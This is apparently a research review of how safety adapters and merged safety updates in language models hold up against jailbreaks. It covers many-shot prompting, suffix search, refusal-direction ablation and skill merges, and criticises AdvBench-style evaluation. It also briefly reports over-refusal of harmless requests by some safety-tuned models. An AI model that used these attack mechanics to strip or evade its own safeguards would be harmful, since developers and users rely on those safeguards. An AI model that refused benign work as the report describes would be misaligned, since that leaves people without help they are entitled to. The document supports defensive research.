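In many-shot prompting, the attacker only has to precede the real request with enough example dialogues in which an assistant complies. Unlike optimizing a suffix, this doesn't require an automated search.

The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. If a prompt lists English words, each followed by its French translation, the model will usually translate the next word too. Likewise, after a hundred dialogues in which the assistant complies, the natural continuation is another compliant answer. Refusal training counteracts this tendency, but the adapter's weights stay the same however many examples the attacker adds.

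### The power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) scaled the attack from a handful of examples to hundreds. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes/no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, adopt the harmful behavior.

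They found that the attack's strength follows a power law. Averaged over many requests,

−log P(harmful answer | n examples) = C·n^(−α) + K.

The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely. C sets the starting point, α sets how quickly extra examples help the attacker, and K is the value the curve approaches for very long prompts. If K is zero, plotting both sides on logarithmic scales gives a straight line, with C as the intercept and α as the steepness. P is the probability of one particular wording, not an attack success rate (ASR), but it can reveal that a model is weakening before any attack succeeds.

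Performance on ordinary tasks, such as trivia questions, follows the same kind of law. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack uses the same mechanism as harmless in-context learning. If so, the attack would be hard to block without making the model less useful. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes.

The standard attack uses an interface that lets the attacker supply earlier turns of the conversation. In an ordinary chat window, an attacker can instead type the whole dialogue into one message with made-up speaker labels. Anil and colleagues found that changing the labels moved the intercept but barely changed the slope.

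### What a change of intercept or slope does

Suppose the harmful answer is a single word, K is zero, and the base model has C = 8 and α = 0.5. One adapter doubles C, and another lowers α to 0.1 without changing C. The table shows the probability of the harmful answer, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Examples in the prompt | Base model (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Higher intercept (C = 16, α = 0.5) | Flatter slope (C = 8, α = 0.1) |
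|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 1.8% |

The adapter with the higher intercept only delays failure. Each figure in its column matches the base model's figure one row up, so the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result. The adapter with the flatter slope lowers the probability at every length beyond one example, and the attacker would need about a billion examples to reach 36.8%. Testing with only one example would be misleading, because at that length the adapter with the higher intercept looks about 3,000 times safer than the base model and the one with the flatter slope looks useless.

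Multiplying C by k multiplies the number of examples needed by k^(1/α). A large enough increase in C could therefore protect a model that accepts only short prompts. Anil and colleagues make this point but warn that combining the examples with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

### Safety training that moved only the intercept

Anil and colleagues tracked C and α during ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning. C rose, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but α didn't fall. They then trained specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to 10 examples and rewarding or demonstrating harmless answers. When they tested prompts with up to 30 examples, C had risen again and α was largely unchanged. They trained full models, apparently without LoRA.

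### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on about 4,000 examples of attacks and ordinary conversations. Each attack example contained 8 to 65 dialogues in which the assistant misbehaved, then a final request with a proper answer. Half of the attack prompts used the model's real markers for user and assistant turns, and half used invented ones.

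The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated appropriate, before and after this training. The longest prompts had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests.

| Test set | No examples | 4 examples | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 98 → 98 | 58 → 98 | 4 → 100 |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 95 → 98 | 96 → 98 | 56 → 98 |
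| Harmful requests, set 2 | 99 → 100 | 94 → 100 | 71 → 99 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 99 → 100 | 97 → 93 | 79 → 96 |

Without examples in the prompt, the original and fine-tuned models are almost indistinguishable. With 48 examples, the original model insults the user nearly every time, while the fine-tuned one never does.

The slope also changed. Adding examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of the four sets. On the first set of harmful requests, the likelihood still rose, but more slowly. From that slope, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would start to reappear at roughly 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens.

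Ackerman and Panickssery think the invented markers explain why their result differs from that of Anil and colleagues. Without the markers, their fine-tuned model didn't generalize beyond its training set. Prompt length may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only up to 48 examples, which is within their training range, whereas Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as their longest training prompts. So the flat slope is well supported up to 48 examples and uncertain beyond that.

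The training did little damage. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn a new task from examples, though judge models rated the original model's style higher in ordinary conversations. It's plausible that a LoRA trained on the same data would also flatten the slope, but Ackerman and Panickssery didn't try one.

### Results on newer models

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept both text and images. In text attacks, adding 12 harmful examples raised the ASR from 10.8% to 46.9% on GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% on Gemini-3.5. The attacks also altered the wording of the inputs, so the examples may not account for all of the harm. These models can also read far more than 12 examples.

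They explain the rise as a contest between a safe and a harmful mode of answering. If λ is the model's initial probability of being in the harmful mode and each of k examples adds evidence w, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

log(λ / (1 − λ)) + kw.

Suppose the initial odds of the harmful mode are 1 to 1,000 and each example adds w = 1 to the log-odds. The log-odds start at −6.9, so seven examples make the harmful mode slightly more likely than the safe one. If safety training cuts the initial odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs 14 examples. Although this curve isn't a power law, training that changes only the starting odds again delays failure, while reducing w weakens every example.

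In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request and recorded the activation at the last token. With one example, the activation lay among those for harmful prompts. As they added examples, it moved steadily toward those for harmless prompts, and with 16 it was clearly among them. This happened in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. An adapter that works by amplifying the model's harm signal may therefore have less to amplify as the prompt grows.

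Chen and colleagues interpret the shift as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning, in which the examples act like training steps. Their derivation relies on approximations, so it supports an analogy between the two but does not prove they are equivalent.

They also tested two fine-tuned defenses against attacks that build up over a long conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR for many-shot prompts fell from 63.5% to 28.0% with MTSA, which uses reinforcement learning, and to 25.0% with MUSE, which uses direct preference optimization. They don't say whether either used LoRA. MUSE also raised refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 9.0% to 28.0%. The comparison covers only one prompt length, so we can't tell whether the slope changed. The length itself is unclear, because the paper reports the 63.5% result for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another.

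More examples don't always help the attacker. Without a defense, the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 64 examples, while on Qwen2.5-7B it rose steadily from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. *PANDAS* (2025) also found no consistent increase on models of about this size, and suggests that small models may make poor use of very long prompts or that their developers trained them against the attack at a particular length. Testers should therefore try several lengths, not just the longest.

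A provider can also change the prompt. Chen and colleagues added one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request, which cut the attack success rate on Llama from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing it before the attacker's examples cut the rate only to 58.0%. Similarly, Anil and colleagues had earlier put refusals at the start of a 205-example prompt, and the rate fell only from 61% to 54%. As with a detector, people who run the model themselves can leave the extra text out.

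### Has anyone tested a safety adapter?

Only one test addresses this directly, and it is limited. In one of their attacks on Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with an optimized suffix. The attack succeeded 16.5% of the time on the base model, 3.3% after refusal training, and never after they added adversarial training on the embeddings and activations. Their paper doesn't say that these models used LoRA, but the published refusal-trained version, LLM-LAT's *llama3-8b-instruct-rt-jailbreak-robust3*, consists of adapter weights rather than a full model.

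So a safety adapter can help against at least one form of the attack. But Sheshadri and colleagues don't give the number of examples, and a single success rate isn't enough to tell a higher intercept from a flatter slope. The suffix also makes the result harder to interpret. When Anil and colleagues combined suffixes with many-shot prompts, the suffix helped the attack a lot when there were no examples and much less in longer prompts. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. For Llama-2-7B-chat without the extra training, it was 20.8% with the StrongREJECT judge and 94.9% with the HarmBench judge.

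Best-of-N jailbreaking sends many variations of a request until one works, and its success also follows a power law. A commenter in the online discussion *best of n jailbreaking* points out that circuit breakers, which developers usually train as LoRAs, changed the exponent slightly on Llama 3. This may not carry over to long prompts with many examples, because Best-of-N repeats attempts rather than examples.

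None of the studies discussed here varies the number of examples against a safety LoRA or a merged safety delta, so the view that a typical adapter will raise the intercept and leave the slope unchanged is an inference from the training of complete models. This view seems a reasonable default for adapters trained on ordinary refusals, but much less so for one trained on many-shot prompts, given what Ackerman and Panickssery achieved. Testing it would mean fitting C and α for the same base model with and without the adapter, using prompts with one to several hundred examples.

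### Does training on short prompts matter?

The safety adapters described earlier were trained mainly on single requests paired with answers. Many-shot prompts can be tens of thousands of tokens long, far longer than anything in that training.

Some evidence suggests that context length alone can weaken safety. *LongSafety* (2025) tested the same instructions with increasingly long contexts and found that Llama 3.1 models gave a continuously smaller share of safe answers. For other models, the content of the context seemed to matter more than its length. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that AI agents' refusal rates shifted unpredictably in long contexts, rising sharply for some models. It suggests training on short sequences as one possible explanation but doesn't test it.

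Other results suggest that safety training can hold up in long prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both refused every harmful request stated outright in the long text, and were less reliable only when they had to piece the request together from fragments. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original model, so some of this safety came from refusing too much. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that a model can learn to resist long attacks by training on short ones. But this applies to training on attacks, which most refusal data doesn't include.

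Short training prompts probably aren't the whole problem. The slopes that Anil and colleagues measured after targeted training covered prompts with fewer than 10 examples as well as longer ones, and extra examples still helped the attacker. An adapter may need training prompts that are long and also contain a pattern of compliance for it to resist. A useful experiment would train one LoRA on short refusals, a second on the same refusals after long harmless text, and a third on refusals after many harmful examples. If only the third had a flatter slope, the adapter would need training to ignore the examples rather than training on long prompts.

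## Does merging the safety update into the weights change its robustness?

Merging a LoRA at full strength doesn't change what the model computes. With the scaling factor folded into B, every input x gives

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx.

Each merged layer produces the same output as the original layer with the adapter attached, so the two versions of the model give every token the same probability. A suffix, a prefilled response opening or a long prompt that works on one version will therefore work on the other. The activations also match, so steering and ablation have the same effect on both.

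Rounding is the one exception. Models usually store weights in 16 bits, and in one common format a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. Merging therefore loses some of the smallest changes, which may occasionally change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. There is no reason to expect this to make the model systematically safer or less safe. Compressing the merged model to 4 bits changes it much more, so a developer who does this should test it again.

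Merging only stops attackers from switching the adapter off. Robustness can change if the developer scales the update, prunes it, or combines it with other updates.

### Safety deltas and task arithmetic

In symbols, with θ for all of a model's weights, a safety delta is

δ = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned,

and a developer adds it to a specialist model with

θ_merged = θ_task + γδ,

where the coefficient γ sets its strength. For a safety LoRA, BA takes the place of δ in each matrix. Adding and subtracting weight differences like this is called task arithmetic. Some methods prune the differences first. DARE sets a random share p of the entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). TIES drops the smallest entries and, where several updates disagree on whether a weight should rise or fall, keeps only the changes in the winning direction.

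Updates can also cancel each other. In the earlier example, r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the model refuses when the amount along r exceeds 3. On a harmful prompt, the base model's layer writes 2 along r, and the "parallel" adapter, here the safety update, adds 5. A skill update adds (−1.8, −2.4, 3). Its third coordinate carries the skill, but the update also lowers the amount along r by 3. An attacker has a suffix that lowers it by another 2.

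| Safety coefficient γ | Safety update, plain request | Safety update, with suffix | Both updates, plain request | Both updates, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

At γ = 1, the model with both updates still refuses the plain request, so a static test would not reveal the problem. But the skill update has reduced the safety margin from four units to one, and the suffix now works. Raising γ to 1.5 fixes this, but it also strengthens whatever effect the safety update has on harmless prompts.

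### RESTA and its successors

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used this arithmetic in a method called RESTA to repair models that refused fewer harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. To compute the safety delta, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers and subtracted the resulting weights from the original weights. They did not subtract a pre-trained model from its chat version because that difference would capture helpfulness as well as safety. They then added the delta, with γ = 0.5, to versions of the model fine-tuned on instructions in Chinese, Hindi or English, on code, or on math.

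On CatQA, a list of 550 harmful questions, the repair cut the average share of unsafe answers from 33.6% to 13.2% for models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.7% for fully fine-tuned ones, compared with 2.2% for the original chat model. The 100 training questions came from CatQA, but the repair also cut the LoRA models' share on HarmfulQA, which covers other topics, from 18.2% to 5.9%. All four test sets, including a sample from AdvBench, contained fixed, plainly worded questions.

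RESTA doesn't work equally well on every model. In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to three public specialist versions of Llama-3-8B. Unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 2.0% for the coding model and from 47.1% to 4.2% for the math model, but rose from 8.3% to 23.3% for the medical model.

EnchTable, their own method, sets the coefficient separately for each model:

γ = β × (length of the specialist's weight change) / (length of δ).

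The method then shrinks the delta further in layers where it overlaps with the specialist's changes. Applying the delta only to the attention layers gave unsafe shares of 2.9%, 0.9% and 0.3%. Adding more of the delta wasn't always safer, since the coding model's unsafe share was lowest at about β = 0.12 and rose with larger values.

SafeMERGE comes closest to merging a safety adapter in the usual sense. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, trained one LoRA on a task and another on safe responses to harmful requests. They compare each layer of the task LoRA with the difference between the aligned and unaligned models. Where the cosine similarity is too low, they replace the task update with a blend,

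ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe.

On Llama-3.1-8B with a math LoRA, this cut unsafe answers on one set of harmful requests from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original model's 11.3%. Math accuracy stayed at about 78%. RESTA cut unsafe answers to 11.9% but lowered math accuracy to 74.2%. Pruning the updates with DARE worked about as well as plain blending. TIES worked for Llama-2 on math but failed on the medical task and on the other three models.

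In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add back only part of the delta. They find the main directions in each layer's output when the aligned model refuses harmful requests, then project the delta onto those directions. After LoRA training on news classification, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 4% of AdvBench requests. With the projected delta it refused all of them, and its classification accuracy barely changed. Confining the safety update to fewer directions may make it easier to remove, but AdvBench refusal rates don't measure that.

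| Study | What the developer merges | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | A whole delta | Four fixed lists of questions |
| Djuhera and colleagues | A safety LoRA, in selected layers | Two fixed lists of requests |
| Zhou and colleagues | The main directions of a delta | Three fixed lists of questions |
| Wu and colleagues | A delta scaled for each model and layer | Four fixed lists, eight kinds of rewording, a one-example in-context attack and an iterative attack |

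Only EnchTable's tests include an attack that adapts to the model being tested, revising its prompt for up to 20 rounds. This attack almost never succeeded, but the scoring marked it as failed whenever the answer contained a phrase from a list that includes "However" and "illegal". A harmful answer containing either word would have counted as a refusal. When requests were reworded to misrepresent their purpose, the repaired coding and math models still gave unsafe answers roughly 25% to 45% of the time, as scored by a judge model.

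### An update written along the refusal direction

A developer can also write a safety update into the weights without training anything. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call their version Rank-One Safety Injection. They estimate the refusal direction r from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

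W′ = W + αr w̄ᵀ,

where w̄ is the average of W's rows and α sets the strength. For an input x, the layer now writes an extra α(w̄ᵀx) along r. In LoRA's notation, this is a merged update of rank 1 with B = αr and A = w̄ᵀ.

The edit lowered Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak from 90.7% to 36.7%. The model still complied with 99% of ordinary instructions. But this is the "parallel" adapter in its purest form, and removing r erases it:

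(I − rrᵀ)W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W + α(r − r(rᵀr))w̄ᵀ = (I − rrᵀ)W,

because rᵀr = 1, however large α is. If the original model is public, the attacker can estimate r from it just as the developer did. An attacker who has only the edited model may find a slightly different direction, and a small part of the update would then survive.

The edit can also work very well on plain requests but do little against jailbreaks. Abu Shairah and colleagues applied it to Dolphin models, whose makers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. The researchers estimated r while a system prompt told the models to refuse, then removed the prompt for testing. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version went from 65.8% to 100% safe responses on CatQA, but its ASR on a collection of well-known jailbreaks fell only from 90.3% to 82.3%.

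### Skill merges under attack

Most people who merge updates want to add a skill, not safety. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how merging in a skill affects a model's existing safety training. They argue that research on merging has relied almost entirely on static tests. They list six safety-aware methods with only static results, including RESTA, SafeMERGE and LED-Merging, and name EnchTable as the exception.

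The study merged two kinds of update into Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One was a math LoRA, and the other was the weight difference between the base model and a public "uncensored" version of it. Using four merge methods (linear merging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES) and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1 produced 120 merged models. Neither kind of update was a safety adapter, and the safety came from the base models' original training.

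The static test used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Ma and colleagues ran the GCG suffix-search attack on selected merged models with 50 of those requests. An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models both classified it as harmful. The table shows ASRs in percent on the same 50 requests for models merged by task arithmetic.

| Model | Plain requests | Suffix search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no merge | 24 | 48 |
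| with math, coefficient 0.6 | 10 | 28 |
| with math, coefficient 1 | 12 | 36 |
| with uncensored update, 0.6 | 52 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no merge | 20 | 22 |
| with math, coefficient 0.6 | 6 | 12 |
| with math, coefficient 1 | 4 | 10 |
| with uncensored update, 0.6 | 30 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B, no merge | 50 | 50 |
| with math, coefficient 0.6 | 64 | 54 |
| with math, coefficient 1 | 58 | 56 |
| with uncensored update, 0.6 | 58 | 68 |

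Qwen and Llama look about equally safe on plain requests, but the suffix search works far better on Qwen. Qwen's ASR under suffix search was already 48% without any merge and was lower with the math update, so these results don't show that adding a harmless skill makes a model easier to jailbreak. The math update didn't necessarily make Qwen safer either, because Ma and colleagues attribute most of the drop on plain requests to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

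The search ran for only 100 steps with 128 candidates each, or 12,800 suffixes per request, and didn't exploit anything specific to merged models, so it isn't an adaptive attack in the strict sense of Nasr and colleagues. Extending it to 500 steps raised the attack success rate to 40% on a Qwen math merge and left it at 12% on the Llama one. A set of six familiar jailbreak wordings did much better, succeeding on 66% to 76% of requests to the Qwen math merges and 22% to 24% for Llama. One wording alone reached 74% on a Qwen merge.

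Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more models with the math update merged in. Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 60% of requests with the jailbreak wordings. Its base model was already at 64% with those wordings, so the weakness again came from the base model. Qwen2.5-14B went from 14% to 70%. Its base model reached 54% with the jailbreak wordings, so the merge may have done some harm, although the difference is only eight successes out of 50 requests. Phi-4-mini stayed at 14%, and Ma and colleagues call it robust. But the suffix search succeeded on 32% of requests to the same merged model and 4% of requests to Gemma, so which model looks safest depends on the attack.

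The merge method made little difference, with static rates differing by at most 3.5 percentage points. But each merge added only one update, so TIES had no conflicts between updates to resolve. This may be why it caused no problems here, although it often failed when Djuhera and colleagues combined a task LoRA with a safety LoRA.

### The safety subspace and a proposed repair

Ma and colleagues also tried to predict from the weights alone which updates would damage safety. For each layer, they subtract an abliterated version of the model from the base model and take the main output directions of the difference, which they call the safety subspace. If abliteration replaced W with (I − rrᵀ)W, the difference is

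W − (I − rrᵀ)W = rrᵀW,

and everything it writes lies along r. The safety subspace is then just the refusal direction under another name. Their measurements fit this, since one direction accounts for nearly all of the difference in every model they compared.

In one check, removing the top direction from Qwen's weights raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 20% to 64%. It lowered a math score from 0.80 to 0.79 and MMLU from 0.74 to 0.73.

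They then measured how much of each update lies inside the subspace. The share was about 0.1% for the math and code updates and 99% for the uncensored update. The 99% figure is high partly because the uncensored update and the subspace both came from abliteration. A tiny share doesn't guarantee that an update is harmless. The math update on Mistral also had a share of 0.1%, yet it raised the ASR on the 400 plain requests from 48% to as much as 66%.

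The proposed repair, SubSafe-Merge, removes the overlapping part before merging:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(I − UUᵀ)τ.

Here τ is the skill update, λ is its coefficient, and the columns of U are the directions of the safety subspace. SaLoRA uses the same kind of projection during training, while SubSafe-Merge applies it to a finished update. The table shows ASRs in percent for the uncensored update with λ = 0.6.

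| Model and test | No merge | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain requests | 20 | 46 | 18 |
| Qwen, suffix search | 48 | 54 | 36 |
| Llama, plain requests | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama, suffix search | 22 | 34 | 16 |
| Mistral, plain requests | 48 | 59 | 48 |
| Mistral, suffix search | 50 | 68 | 66 |

On plain requests, the repair undoes the damage in all three models, but it can't make a weak base model robust. With the six jailbreak wordings, the ASR on Qwen was 76% without a merge, 72% after the plain merge and 76% after the repair.

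The repair also misses damage outside the subspace. Another public model had lost its refusals through fine-tuning rather than abliteration, and only 0.1% of its update lay inside the subspace. Merging that update into Qwen raised the ASR on plain requests from 20% to 47%, and SubSafe-Merge lowered it only to 45%. For an abliterated model with an overlap of 32%, the repair lowered the ASR from 62% to 42%. Of six uncensored versions of Qwen surveyed, five gave many more harmful answers than the original, but only one had an overlap near 100%. To find out whether a downloaded update is dangerous, a developer would do better to test the model it came from than to measure the overlap.

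Ma and colleagues also compared the repair with a version of SafeMERGE and found little difference. Their version sets the suspicious parts of the update to zero instead of blending in a safety LoRA, so the comparison doesn't show how a merged safety adapter holds up under attack.

Attackers may not need to search for a new suffix for every merged model. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* that suffixes can transfer between merged models built on the same base, even when every model used in the merge had safety training.

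None of these studies merges a safety adapter with a skill update and then re-optimizes the attacks against the merged model. Such a test could combine one safety LoRA and one skill LoRA, vary both coefficients, and, for each merged model, rerun the suffix search and re-estimate and remove the refusal direction. The natural baseline would be the safety LoRA merged alone at full strength, and any attack results for the attached version would already apply to it.

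## Why do scores on AdvBench miss these failures?

The studies of merged updates, like many other studies of safety adapters, relied almost entirely on fixed lists of harmful requests. AdvBench is among the most used of these lists. An adapter can score close to zero on it and still fail when an attacker prefills the response, runs a new suffix search or removes the refusal direction. Some of the reasons are specific to AdvBench, but most apply to any fixed list of plain requests.

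### What AdvBench contains

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced both AdvBench and the GCG suffix search. One part of AdvBench is a set of harmful texts for a model to reproduce word for word. The other, which most people mean by "AdvBench", is a list of 520 harmful requests (500 in the paper's description). Each request comes with the opening of a compliant answer, and GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model start its answer that way. A plain AdvBench test sends the model only the request, without a suffix or the opening.

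Nearly every request in AdvBench is a single sentence that states its harmful purpose outright, such as a demand for a script that spreads malware. Many ask for almost the same thing. Chao, Robey and colleagues, who introduced the PAIR attack in 2023, counted about two dozen requests for bomb-making instructions and picked out a less repetitive set of 50 requests.

This repetition makes results look more precise than they are. If a model gives no harmful answers to n independent requests, its true rate of harmful answers is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 0.6% for 520 independent requests, but 3% if the 520 amount to only 100 distinct ones.

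Zou, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task. Their code approximates this by searching the answer for refusal phrases, and many later studies used similar phrase lists.

AdvBench requests are also easy to recognize. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish benchmark requests from those in their adapters' training data. Given one of each, it identified the benchmark request 99.8% of the time for AdvBench, compared with 97.8% for SorryBench and 96.4% for HEx-PHI, two other fixed lists. When both requests came from the training data, it did no better than chance.

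The three lists can give very different results for the same adapter. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Yi-1.5-9B, which had lost its original refusals before Kumar and colleagues added a LoRA.

| Yi-1.5-9B | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | SorryBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 73.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| Standard DPO adapter | 2.1 | 10.9 | 17.8 |
| Curriculum adapter | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6.6 |

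Without an adapter, the lists are about equally hard. With the standard adapter, the harmful rate is eight times higher on SorryBench than on AdvBench, although both contain plain requests and nobody attacked the model. But AdvBench isn't always the easiest list. On Qwen3-8B, the standard adapter did worse on AdvBench (45.9%) than on the other two (33.3% and 35.2%).

Uneven coverage of topics in the training data probably explains part of this. Topics that each made up less than 5% of the training requests accounted for 39% of the requests in the three benchmarks. The standard adapters gave harmful answers to 29.7% of requests on those topics and to 16.5% of requests on the others.

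### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT

AdvBench supplies only requests, and three benchmarks from 2024 improve on it by including attacks. HarmBench runs attacks and can optimize them against the model under test. JailbreakBench collects attack prompts that researchers have submitted, and StrongREJECT applies published jailbreaks, most of which are the same for every model.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Scoring | Attacks |
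|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Refusal phrases, in the original code | None in the list itself |
| HarmBench | 510, including 400 with text only | A classifier trained for the purpose | 18 automated methods in the original comparison |
| JailbreakBench | 100, plus 100 harmless counterparts | A judge model | A growing archive of submitted prompts |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | A grader that also considers how useful the answer is | 37 jailbreaks in the original comparison |

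Readers can't tell how hard a test was from the benchmark's name. A "HarmBench score" may come from 400 plain requests, as in Ma and colleagues' static test of merged models, or from a new search for an adversarial suffix on each request. Prompts from the JailbreakBench archive are transfer attacks unless someone made them for the model being tested.

### Average and worst case

A score on a fixed list is an average, but an attacker needs only one method that works. Suppose a tester tries m attacks on n requests, and s(i, a) is 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request i and 0 otherwise. The results can be summarized in three ways:

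average over attacks = (1/nm) Σₐ Σᵢ s(i, a),

best single attack = maxₐ (1/n) Σᵢ s(i, a),

best attack for each request = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₐ s(i, a).

The average success rate across attacks is never higher than the best single attack's rate, which is never higher than the rate for an attacker who tries every attack on each request. If five attacks on the same 100 requests succeed 0, 2, 3, 5 and 40 times, the average is 10% and the best single attack reaches 40%. An attacker who tries all five on each request succeeds on between 40% and 50% of requests, depending on how much their successes overlap.

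The gaps can be much larger in practice. Kuo and colleagues tried weight edits on SEAM, a safeguard that appears to use full fine-tuning. The attack success rate was 4% for a random edit and 96% for the best edit on each request.

Averages can also rank defenses in the wrong order. The next table shows harm scores (from 0 to 1), averaged over eight base models, for two LoRA defenses under the five attacks Brugere and colleagues used.

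| Attack | Latent adversarial training | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | 0.436 | 0.368 |
| Ablation with an offset | 0.043 | 0.386 |
| Removal of several local directions | 0.139 | 0.351 |
| Heretic | 0.506 | 0.371 |
| Prefilling | 0.003 | 0.286 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.352 |
| Worst | 0.506 | 0.386 |

Latent adversarial training looks safer on average because it does so well against two of the attacks, but ART is safer against an attacker who picks the most effective method.

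A tester can't reliably predict which attack will be strongest. Heretic was the strongest attack on all eight undefended models, but it was one of the weaker ones against INSEP. For ART, the ranking of the five attacks varied almost at random from one base model to the next. According to Brugere and colleagues, the papers that introduced earlier defenses against abliteration each tested their defense against at most one abliteration attack.

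### What a plain request leaves unchanged

A plain AdvBench test estimates how often a model gives harmful answers to the benchmark's requests. Suffixes and many-shot prompts change the request, prefilling adds the start of an answer, and ablation and steering change the model's internal computation. Adding more plain requests makes the estimate more precise but gives no information about how the model responds under these attacks.

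The clearest evidence is the SEAM test, in which Kuo and colleagues kept AdvBench's requests and the judge the same and changed only the model's weights. The model went from no harmful answers to harmful answers on almost every request, and the wording of the requests can't explain the change because it stayed the same. The requests can still be used in a demanding test if the tester combines them with an attack.

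For LoRA adapters, the evidence is less direct, because Kumar and colleagues used different requests for their plain tests and their attacks.

### When test prompts enter the training

AdvBench is public and convenient, so researchers also use it to train defenses and to find refusal directions. Later AdvBench scores can then be meaningless as a test of how a model handles new requests.

Brugere and colleagues were careful not to test INSEP on its training prompts. Their basic training pool has 1,627 harmful prompts, 64 of them from AdvBench, and they measured harm on a separate list, CatQA. An automatic check confirmed that no prompt appeared in both. But anyone who later tests an INSEP adapter on all of AdvBench may include those 64 training prompts, which make up 12% of AdvBench.

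The attacks also had some overlap with the test data, because the layer to edit was chosen partly by trying 40 prompts from the CatQA test set. This gives the attacks a small advantage and can make a defense look weaker than it is.

Chua and colleagues computed HARC's directions from 300 AdvBench requests and measured attack success on JailbreakBench, which includes some requests from AdvBench. They checked that the attack prompts didn't appear in the training data, but their description of the check doesn't mention the 300 requests, so a few requests may have been used both to compute the directions and to measure attack success. The effect is probably small, because removing a few prompts would hardly change a direction averaged over 300.

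Checks for exact matches also miss paraphrases. Brugere and colleagues reworded and translated the original prompts to make a larger training pool of 5,056 prompts, and such a check would find few of the new versions. Keeping whole benchmarks and their paraphrases out of training and direction-finding is safer.

### Judges and refusal phrases

Scoring errors can hide failures even when the test itself is sound. Kumar and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 100 answers it had labeled harmful and 100 it had labeled safe. Two of the researchers read all 200 without seeing the labels or knowing which model had written each answer, and they agreed with the judge on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had labeled a harmful answer safe.

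Kumar and colleagues conclude that their harm rates are mild underestimates, but the error could be larger for models with very low scores. With the standard adapter, the judge labeled 97.9% of Yi's AdvBench answers safe, which gives a harm rate of 2.1%. If 13% of the answers labeled safe were really harmful, the true rate would be about 15%. It is probably much closer to 2.1%, because most of the answers labeled safe with that adapter are likely to be clear refusals, while the sample also included answers from models without an adapter. But the paper doesn't break the errors down by model, so the size of the correction is unknown.

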